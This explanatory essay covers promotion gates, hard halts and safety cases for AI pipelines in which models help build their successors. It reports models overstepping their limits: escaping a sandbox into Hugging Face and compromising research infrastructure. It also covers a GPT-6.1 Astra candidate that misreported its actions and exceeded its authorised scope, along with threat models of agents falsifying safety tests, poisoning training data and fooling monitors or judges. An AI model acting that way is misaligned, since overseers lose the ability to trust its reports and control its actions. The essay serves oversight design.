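# Promotion gates and hard halts for AI systems that build other AI systems

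## What promotion gates and hard halts are

A promotion gate is a point in an AI system's development where a new version moves to the next stage only if it meets criteria written beforehand. A hard halt stops a running system from the outside, whether or not the system cooperates. Engineers have long used both. AI developers now have another reason to want them, because AI systems write much of the code and run many of the experiments that go into their own successors.

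### The pipeline and who does the work in it

Developers of the most capable models work in roughly five steps. They propose a change, such as a new training method or a different mix of data, and train a model with it. They then evaluate the model's abilities and safety before using it inside the company, which is called internal deployment. The last step is public release, though some models never reach it. Internal deployment is important because its uses include research on later models, so a model can help build its successors before anyone outside the company has used it.

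OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the work of the company's coding agents (models that write and run code over many steps) into six phases devised by the research group Epoch AI: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agent use grew in every category between January and August 2026. Research and infrastructure code dominated in January and has expanded since, and technical help and run monitoring have grown notably. High-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what the agents produce. AI systems are therefore used heavily in training and evaluation but little in proposing what to do. People at OpenAI still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

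OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does clearly specified research work while people direct it, and that can handle jobs big enough to keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. This ratio measures running time. It shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out, but not how many researchers they could replace. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

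*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged. A broader measure from September uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large portions of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", which means that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and worked at AL3 or above in more than 90% of it. None of the work reached AL5. The share that Claude led had been under 1% in February, according to Mint, or 1% in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of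 work*. Anthropic measured this steep rise itself, using Slack messages and other internal records.

None of these figures measures how much faster research goes. The best outside evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. Its central figure, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's models have climbed that index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

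The 1.9 estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices of analysis gave METR anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the work (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If capabilities are improving at only twice the old rate, then either those self-reports are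 inflated or something other than individual productivity holds research back, and probably both.

### The terms, on one example

From here on, we use a hypothetical example in which an automated research agent works to improve a coding model. The agent proposes 100 modified versions, one after another, and a gate must accept or refuse each before the next one arrives. The agent runs on the version of the coding model that the developer last approved, so each acceptance also changes the agent.

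The *candidate* is the version being considered for promotion, such as version 41, which the agent trained on a new mix of data. The *incumbent* is the approved version now in use, and the gate compares the candidate with it. If the gate refused versions 38 to 40, the incumbent is still version 37. A simple *promotion gate* would let version 41 replace version 37 only if it solved at least as many of 500 programming tasks that the developer had kept out of training. A *hard halt* stops something already running. If version 41 began probing the company's network during its tests, a controller beyond its reach would cut off its machines. OpenAI did something similar on 20 July 2026, when it shut down the service that its training ran on after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

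A gate can go wrong in two directions. It commits a *false acceptance* if version 41 is worse than version 37 and gets through anyway, perhaps because the 500 tasks happened to suit it. It commits a *false rejection* if version 41 is better and fails on an unlucky run. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, put this formally. They write J(p) for the true quality of program p, which may be impossible to compute, and V(p, q) for the gate's verdict on replacing p with q, where 1 means accept. The gate must always finish and return an answer. It is sound if V(p, q) = 1 only when J(q) > J(p), and complete if V(p, q) = 1 every time that J(q) > J(p). A false acceptance breaks soundness and a false rejection breaks completeness. (For a gate that tests safety rather than improvement, read "safe enough" for "better".)

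A gate is trivially sound if it rejects every model and trivially complete if it accepts every model. A false rejection wastes one round of the agent's work, but a false acceptance makes the worse model the incumbent. That model then helps to write version 42 and is the standard that version 42 is judged against.

A gate is *fail-closed* if it blocks promotion whenever a check is missing, broken or unreadable. For example, if the test server crashes halfway through version 41's tasks, version 37 stays in place. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For version 41, the argument might be that the model can safely write code on isolated machines because it has no network access and failed every attempt to break out in testing. That argument would no longer hold if the model were given network access, regardless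 of its test scores.

### What a deterministic gate promises

A deterministic gate always returns the same verdict for the same recorded evidence, so nobody has discretion at the moment of decision. Suppose the record shows that version 41 solved 412 of the 500 tasks and version 37 solved 409. The rule gives "accept", and an auditor who applies it to the same record a year later will get "accept" again. A manager with a launch date cannot change the verdict by arguing, and an outsider can check whether the developer followed its own rule.

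The promise covers only the step from evidence to verdict, so the evidence itself can still be flawed. Version 41 might solve 405 tasks on a second run because model outputs vary. The 500 tasks might not test security, so a model that writes exploitable code could pass them comfortably. Or the agent might have found out what the scoring program looks for and trained version 41 to produce it. In the first case, the verdict depends on which run was recorded. In the other two, the gate consistently accepts version 41.

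A current dispute over one of Anthropic's thresholds shows how much can depend on the evidence. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to capabilities, contains a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute this to AI. Anthropic's public risk report in August described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR worked from the private version and calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In early November Anthropic stated in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works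 at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

If that threshold were a deterministic gate that triggered at 2.0, an input of 1.97 or 1.9 would not trigger it, but 2.8, the top of METR's confidence interval, would. The result would follow entirely from the input, so the disagreement would be about which input to use. Making that disagreement visible is some progress, but much less than the word "deterministic" might suggest.

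### Why it matters that the pipeline changes its own builder

Software companies have used automatic gates for decades. A coding model needs more than a payroll program does, mainly because a new release of the model changes the system that will write the next one.

When one AI system builds another, errors can pass from the first to the second. In a classic example from ordinary computing, Ken Thompson used his 1984 Turing Award lecture to describe a compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) with a hidden back door that it copied into every new compiler it built. Inspecting the new compiler's source code would not reveal the back door. An AI pipeline has more ways to pass on flaws. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that generate large amounts of synthetic training data and plant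 dangerous knowledge or goals in it. Flaws can also spread without bad intent. If version 12 of the coding model has a faulty habit and writes the training examples for version 13, the habit may well carry over, and withdrawing version 12 later does not remove the data it produced.

The builder can also influence its own tests. Clymer and colleagues list agents that falsify the results of safety experiments, slip bugs into research code, or fail to report harmful behaviour when evaluating other models. They present these as threat models from a two-day expert workshop, not as observed incidents. Moser and colleagues raise a more mundane worry that is harder to dismiss. Once whatever proposes the changes can anticipate the gate, it can optimise for passing the gate instead of for the goal. By version 60, the research agent has 59 past verdicts to learn from, so it can work out what gets through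 without access to the test tasks.

The number of changes also strains human review. By June 2026 human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automatic monitor screens every action before it happens, and another system reviews the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, so they are only spot-checking the automated systems that do the reviewing.

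Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that faster generations make this worse, because each one leaves less time to check a model before it helps build the next. Anthropic has responded with a waiting period. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile write-up of an essay that chief executive Dario Amodei published on 30 November, the company now makes every new frontier-advancing model wait 14 days before it may help with research on later ones, though it may do safety work in the meantime. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. A waiting period alone is about as deterministic as a gate can be, because its only criterion is a date. It guarantees time to study the model but sets no standard for the results.

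### Where the idea comes from

Large engineering projects have long moved in phases with a formal review between them. NASA projects have to show that they are ready at "key decision points" before they enter the next phase. In the 1980s the management scholar Robert Cooper popularised a similar scheme for product development called Stage-Gate, in which managers at each gate decide whether to continue, stop, wait or send the work back. These gates have written criteria, but people weigh the evidence and can be persuaded to change their minds.

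Automated software release removed much of that discretion. A programmer submits a change, a server builds the program and runs a set of tests, and a failed test blocks the change without a meeting. Many companies then send the new version to a small share of users and automatically return to the old one if error rates climb. This works well when failures show up quickly and going back is easy, but those conditions are less safe to assume for a model that has already helped train its successor.

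Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 for a program that rewrites itself, has the strictest gate. The program contains a problem solver and a proof searcher, and it may rewrite any part of its own code, including the searcher. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its initial code and the utility function it is meant to maximise. It makes a rewrite only if the searcher finds a proof that making it now yields more expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. The second option includes any rewrites the search might find later, so the proof also shows that waiting for a better one is not worthwhile.

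The Gödel machine rules out false acceptances if its axioms are true and consistent, but it allows false rejections. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any sufficiently rich formal system of this sort leaves some true statements without a proof, so the machine may have to reject rewrites that would help. The bigger obstacle is practical: nobody knows how to write down axioms from which one could prove that version 41 of a large coding model will serve its users better than version 37, so the gates that developers can build rely on test results.

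## Dividing the pipeline into stages and writing the pass rules

Test results are sometimes wrong, so the position of each gate in the pipeline matters a great deal. A false acceptance at one step wastes an afternoon of computing, while at another it affects every later model. Before writing any pass rule, a developer should therefore list what a candidate gains at each step.

### What a candidate gains at each step

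For version 41 of the coding model, the list might look like this:

| Step | What version 41 gains | What remains after the developer withdraws it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Compute, practice tasks, tools inside a sandbox (an isolated environment) | Very little if the sandbox held |
| Internal deployment | Staff messages, company code, internal systems, wider internet access, a part in building version 42 | Code it wrote, training data it generated, grades it gave to other models |
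| Release on the developer's own servers | Users, their files and accounts | Whatever it did or leaked while in use |
| Publication of the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | Copies that anyone can run and modify | All of those copies |

Gates should be stricter where a bad candidate would do more damage relative to the benefit of a good one. Let B be the benefit of promoting a good candidate, D the damage a bad one does before and after its withdrawal, and p the probability, given all the evidence, that this candidate is bad. Promotion is worthwhile only if (1 − p)B > pD, which means p < B/(B + D). If the damage is as large as the benefit, p has to be below 50%. If it is nine times as large, p has to be below 10%, and if it is 999 times as large, below 0.1%. D keeps growing if nobody can stop the damage. Nobody has good numbers for B and D, so the formula can't be used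 as an actual gate, but it gives a reason not to run the same tests with the same pass mark at every step.

Developers have traditionally worried most about release. For a model that helps to build its successors, the step into internal deployment deserves a gate at least as strict as the one before release on the developer's own servers. A company can take a model away from its users within hours, but it will struggle to find every line of code and every training example that the model contributed. The most advanced systems will also reach the developer's own staff before anyone else, as Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, point out. They call internal deployment a key source of both benefits and risks. (Publishing the weights is harder still to undo, for developers who do that.)

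Good records can make a step easier to reverse. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI now recommends that a training pipeline make it easy to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, so that the developer can remove the effects. If version 41 turned out to be deceptive, such a record would show which of version 42's training examples it had written. Retraining version 42 without them could still be very expensive.

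The top row of the table carries more risk than it appears to. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing unreleased models when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models had not yet reached a deployment gate. In October, the UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) described risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". A pipeline therefore needs a gate before training as well as one before deployment.

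### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage, and OpenAI evaluates the safeguards along with the model.

During research, OpenAI trains and tests models in sandboxes that restrict their privileges. It runs the work inside virtual machines, which separate it from the underlying computer, and cuts the entire cluster off from the live internet. Teams of its strongest models continually attack these defenses, trying to reach the internet or contact agents that should be off limits. OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring at this stage because it cannot yet count on the model to act as its developers intend.

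OpenAI has to remove much of that containment when employees start using the model for practical work. They can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, codebases and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then depends more on alignment, system-level controls and real-time monitoring, which looks for data leaks and attempts to get around security restrictions. It monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. External deployment gives more people and organisations access to the model, so OpenAI has to rely even more on alignment.

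So the developer gradually replaces a safeguard that it can test by attacking it with one that is much harder to test. This is probably unavoidable, since a model with no access to anything is not much use. The gate before internal deployment therefore needs better evidence about the model's behaviour than the gate before research did, and a pass at one gate does not carry over to the next.

OpenAI's standard for a review is whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access, which people have to judge. The company says its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so it is unclear whether every promotion goes that far. These are gates in the older engineering sense, where people weigh evidence at fixed points, and only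 some parts of these gates could be deterministic.

### Safety cases before a training run

OpenAI had already proposed a gate inside the research stage. Its guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), would require structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

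*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) already argued that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes, so a training run that satisfies them does not qualify the finished model for internal use.

Some of the guidelines could become fixed rules that a script checks. One is that developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block the run. Another is that automated graders should never see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, because a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to hide things from the people and programs that monitor it. The guidelines also include a pre-mortem, in which staff imagine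 that the run has gone wrong and write down why, but a script could not check this.

Several senior people then review the case, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run, according to IT之家's report on the guidelines. If each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw and they judge independently, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if they all trust the same summary, they may all miss it 20% of the time, and the two extra vetoes add no protection. Extra vetoes also block more sound runs. If each reviewer independently blocks 10% of them, the three together block 27%. The blogger thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the vetoes are not all held at one level of management. That would help mainly by making the reviewers less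 alike.

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. One reason is that training changes the system the safety case describes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to "a given context", so a case that was sound for the model at the start of a run may be wrong about the model a week later. OpenAI partly deals with this by tracking signs of misalignment across training steps and using them to help decide whether a run should continue (*How we measure alignment*).

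thezvi thinks that even the full list would fall short of a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants developers to count an incident as soon as a model tries to do something forbidden, even if a safeguard stops it. He is right about this, at least for gates. If a gate counts only successful escapes, then a better sandbox makes the model inside it look better behaved, and the model may advance to a stage where it has no such sandbox.

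### Capability levels that trigger duties

Every candidate goes through a staged review. Developers also set capability thresholds, and they take on extra duties when a model reaches one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

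Each has two levels. A model at the High level could significantly increase existing risks, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys the model, with security controls in place during development. A model at the Critical level could open a new route to severe harm that has no precedent. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model. The duties for cybersecurity and self-improvement differ in an interesting way:

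| Level | The model can... | OpenAI must... |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws | Meet its High standard for security, for safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
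| Self-improvement, High | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 | Meet its High standard for security |
| Self-improvement, Critical | Fully automate AI research and development | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

At the High level, OpenAI's framework sets lighter requirements for self-improvement than for hacking. It lists safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment for a model that is good at hacking, but not for one that is good at building models, even though the latter's work goes into its successors. Elsewhere, the framework provides for a report on such safeguards for any model that is High in any of the three categories, but reporting on safeguards is a weaker requirement than meeting a standard for them.

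OpenAI gives two indicators for Critical self-improvement. One is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The other is a generational improvement, like that from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of that shorter time. If "several months" means three, the pipeline would produce about three new generations before this indicator was met. OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator, and it is hard to see how it could work as a gate. The superhuman agent would make a better gate, but nobody has a fixed test for one.

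Anthropic's threshold, introduced in the last section, is a twofold acceleration, while OpenAI's is fivefold over 2024. Anthropic also counts acceleration that it only expects, so its rule would trigger much sooner. METR's central estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic is almost at the twofold line and less than halfway to fivefold, though the baselines differ and the comparison is rough. However, Anthropic has to show that the acceleration is plausibly due to AI, which leaves more room for dispute than a count of weeks. Its rule still seems better for a pipeline that changes its own builder, because people can argue over attribution before the acceleration becomes dangerous, while OpenAI's lagging indicator needs several months of acceleration. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI maintained in September that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not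 happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe.

The cybersecurity category has already been tested. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that its upcoming model Astra might have Critical capabilities, and on 1 September it confirmed this in *Path to Astra*, making Astra its first model at that level. In the meantime it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It released the model later in September. The framework permits this, because the duty to halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI also writes the standard. The threshold did make OpenAI delay training, which was expensive, but a developer that controls the condition for ending a halt can end it whenever it is satisfied with its own work.

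A threshold also fails if the developer underestimates the model. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in July because it had underestimated what the model could do. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the new monitoring applies to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, Astra's predecessor. This trigger is safer because the duty to monitor starts well below the level at which the danger is supposed to begin. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

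In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version yet, and when it classified Astra in September it still referred to the April 2025 version.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more ambitious idea around the end of November. They want shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and a company would have to show sufficient safeguards before its models passed each limit. The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the limits on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the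 word that comes next at each of N places, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

A single number like this would suit a deterministic gate, but it misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as Pachocki acknowledges. A developer could make a model far more capable through reinforcement learning while its perplexity hardly changed. Laboratories also cannot easily compare their values, and outsiders cannot check the ones OpenAI published because it computed them with internal code. For the first limit, Altman and Brockman want the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. That part of the proposal looks more useful than the choice of measure.

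### The minimum mitigations of April 2025

Outside the companies, Clymer and colleagues proposed four measures for developers whose AI systems do much of the research, and tied them to two thresholds. A laboratory reaches Threshold One when giving up AI agents for its software research would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. If halving the staff roughly halves output, any true productivity gain above about twofold meets this threshold. Some Anthropic staff estimate their own gain at twelvefold, so the company may well have passed the threshold, even if those estimates are much too high.

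By that point, developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems. They should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. Threshold Two comes when agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, using less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run and help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. By then, developers should be quick to tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks from AI-accelerated research. Their security should also be able to stop both well-resourced attackers and their own AI systems from stealing the software.

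The workshop participants describe these thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", but a developer could still turn some of the measures into pass criteria. For example, it could start unauthorised training runs on purpose and require that its tools catch every one. "Thoroughly understand" is much harder to test, and it is probably the most important of the four. The paper also warns that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. If that is right, a developer that starts preparing only when a threshold triggers would have to halt for about two years or more before it could pass the gate.

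### Four forms of pass rule

A gate's rule usually takes one of a few forms. One is an absolute ceiling, a fixed limit such as a deception rate of at most 3% on a given set of tasks. The limit does not depend on the incumbent model, so it stays the same even if each new model is slightly worse than the last. But the ceiling only makes sense if the deception rate in the test is close to the rate in use.

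A non-regression rule requires only that the candidate be no worse than the incumbent on a named measure. The test therefore has to rank the two models correctly but need not get their levels right. OpenAI's post on measuring alignment gives some evidence that tests are better at ranking. In a study it describes, models that often reasoned about what the evaluator wanted were more likely to respect warnings in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests got the level wrong. But the models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. On this evidence, a non-regression rule is better supported than a ceiling. However, a new generation can recognise artificial tests that fooled the old one, which makes the comparison unfair. A non-regression rule also allows the incumbent's faults to persist. If the incumbent deceives users in 10% of tasks, the rule allows its successor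 to do the same. A developer should normally use a non-regression rule and a ceiling together.

A completeness rule requires that all the evidence exist, whatever it shows. OpenAI now has such a rule. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. A computer can enforce this without any discretion because it only has to check whether the link exists. The check doesn't assess whether the safety case is good, so all the judgement is left to whoever approves it.

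Missing evidence also calls for a third verdict, "hold", besides accept and refuse. The incumbent stays in place, as it would after a refusal, but the developer collects more evidence on the same candidate instead of building a new one. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group can already recommend further evaluation instead of approval. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold for part of August while the company gathered "more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs. A hold has to freeze the candidate's access, and pause its training if it is still being trained, because a model that keeps training or working for the staff has in effect passed. The rule should also state beforehand what evidence would end the hold and when the hold becomes a refusal. Otherwise the developer can keep testing until one result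 is good enough.

If a gate combines everything into one weighted score, gains in capability can hide an increase in deception. Suppose the incumbent solves 70% of the tasks and deceives the user in 2% of them, while a candidate solves 76% and deceives in 4%. If the score is capability minus deception, the incumbent gets 68 and the candidate gets 72, so the candidate passes. On 100,000 tasks a day, deceptive answers rise from 2,000 to 4,000. After five promotions of this kind, the score has risen every time and the deception rate has reached 12%.

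This candidate would fail if a point of deception counted more than three times as much as a point of capability. With a weight of five, it would need more than ten extra points of capability to pass, and a later candidate might have them. Under any finite weight, a sufficiently capable model can pass despite its deception. This is particularly bad for a research agent, because its capability makes each deception more dangerous.

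A gate with hard criteria does not trade one measure against another. It could apply these rules in order:

1. If any available result is above its ceiling, or worse than the incumbent's on a protected measure, refuse.
2. If any required result is missing, unreadable or from a different version, hold.
3. If the candidate solves fewer tasks than the incumbent, refuse.
4. Otherwise, accept.

The candidate with 4% deception fails at the first rule, so its six extra points don't affect the decision. The order of the rules matters a little, because if the gate checked for missing results first, a team could keep a failed candidate on hold by leaving one report unfinished.

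Hard criteria can reject strong candidates over tiny differences. This gate would also refuse a candidate that solved 90% of the tasks but whose deception rate had risen from 2.0% to 2.1%, which could easily be chance. A small margin, fixed in advance and matched to the number of test tasks, prevents most such refusals. A developer could also put the ceiling on the risk itself instead of a test score. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from several sources, including loss of control. But two careful assessors could easily arrive at very different probabilities, so a ceiling on them would be deterministic only after someone had settled on an estimate.

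### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI faced a choice much like the invented one. It decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, which had come out less than a month before. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to Maxwell Zeff of the *Wall Street Journal*, whose report thezvi quotes at length. The new model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive, in that it was not always honest with users about which actions it had or had not taken. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorisation, pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission and at times reaching for outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

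This resembles a non-regression rule, because OpenAI compared the new model with the incumbent on named measures and refused it for doing worse. OpenAI also had the means to apply such a rule, because it keeps fixed sets of test tasks and tracks the results across generations to find regressions. The sets described in its post on measuring alignment cover agents that mislead users or exceed their permissions, which are close to the two faults Jain described.

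Yet the decision probably rested more on judgement than on a rule. Jain spoke of higher levels of deception but named no limit that the model had exceeded. The thresholds in the Preparedness Framework concern what a model can do, so a model does not cross one by becoming more deceptive. Altman told CNBC that the decision was part of the "normal course" of business, since the model would not have been good for users. In November OpenAI said it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Both descriptions may be true, but with a written rule the company could have cited the criterion instead.

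A deterministic gate would also let an outsider with the test results predict what OpenAI will do next time. OpenAI lost fairly little by skipping one version, because a capable predecessor was already on sale. Without a gate, the outsider could not say what OpenAI would have decided if the same regressions had come with a much larger gain in capability, or just after a competitor's release. Still, people who look at a model and refuse to ship it are doing better than a formula that accepts it, as the weighted score above would.

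The refusal also applied only to this version. OpenAI hopes to make later GPT-6 models by further training the same base model, which predates this round of reinforcement learning. That is reasonable if the faults came from the reinforcement learning. If they came from the base model, they may well return in the next candidate, and a non-regression rule should then compare that candidate with GPT-6 Astra, not with the version that failed.

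### When a model's verdict can count as evidence

A deception rate like the ones in these examples often comes from another language model acting as a judge, because people cannot read tens of thousands of transcripts. The gate can still be deterministic, because the judge's answers can be part of the recorded evidence. If the judge marked 20 of 1,000 transcripts as deceptive, the rule uses 2%, even if a second run would have marked 23. The developer must fix the judge's version, instructions and settings before the candidate arrives, and keep the first set of answers, so that nobody can rerun the judge until it gives a passing rate.

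The developer also needs to check whether the number can be trusted. Clymer and colleagues advise developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling justification for trusting them. At the least, the developer should have people label a sample of transcripts and measure how often the judge misses deception or reports deception where there is none. The sample should include transcripts from the candidate, because the judge's errors can change from one model to the next. Suppose the incumbent deceives users in 4% of tasks and the judge catches half of these cases, so it reports 2%. The candidate deceives users in 8% of tasks but hides it better, so the judge catches only a quarter of the cases and also reports 2%. A non-regression rule would then accept the candidate even though it deceives users twice as often.

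The judge should also not be the candidate, the incumbent or a close relative of either, since a model may share its relatives' blind spots or have reasons to pass them. In a pipeline where each version helps to build the next, that excludes most of the models a developer has. Under a cautious rule, a report of deception would be enough to hold a candidate until a person had looked at the transcript, but a clean report would count towards promotion only if the judge's measured miss rate on that candidate was low enough. If nobody had measured the miss rate, the gate would treat the clean report as missing evidence.

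## Deciding from noisy tests, once and over many rounds

Even with a perfect judge, a gate's tests cover only a sample of what a candidate will do. Version 41 could finish 300 test tasks without leaking a password and then leak one in its first week of real work. How many clean trials the gate should require depends on the failure rate the developer wants to rule out and how often the developer is willing to be wrong.

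### One decision

Suppose the gate accepts version 41 only if it has no failures in n trials. If the version's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, it passes one trial with probability 1 − p and all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer wants to keep out any model that fails 1% of the time or more, and will tolerate a 5% chance of letting one in. The hardest such model to catch fails exactly 1% of the time, so n has to satisfy 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07, so the gate needs 299 clean trials. To exclude a failure rate of 0.1%, it needs 2,995. For small p, the required number of trials is close to 3/p.

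People often call this "95% confidence". The remaining 5% is the chance that a bad model passes. A model that passes can have much less than a 95% chance of being good, because that also depends on what the agent proposes. Suppose the agent proposes 90 bad models, which fail 1% of the time, and ten good ones, which fail 0.01% of the time. The gate will let through about 4.5 of the bad models and 9.7 of the good ones, so nearly a third of the accepted models will be bad.

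The zero-failure rule also often rejects decent candidates. A model that fails 0.1% of the time, ten times better than the limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. A developer can reduce this risk by running 473 trials and allowing one failure, which keeps the false-acceptance rate at 5% and lets that model pass 92% of the time. The developer must choose this rule before seeing any results. If it instead uses the 299-trial test and retries once with new tasks after a failure, a model at the 1% limit has almost a 10% chance of passing overall.

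These numbers hold only if the trials are independent. Suppose the developer gets its 300 trials by running 30 tasks ten times each. If the task alone determines whether the model fails, the repeats add no information, and passing all 30 tasks only rules out failure rates above 9.5%.

The tests also have to resemble real use. Say that one real session in ten lasts for hours, that version 41 fails in 10% of those, and that no test lasts longer than a few minutes. The model then fails in 1% of real sessions and never in a test, and extra trials of the same kind will not reveal it. (A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them causes the same problem in a less innocent way.)

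### The same rule a hundred times

If all 100 of the research agent's proposals are worthless and each has a 5% chance of passing the gate, the gate will accept five of them on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

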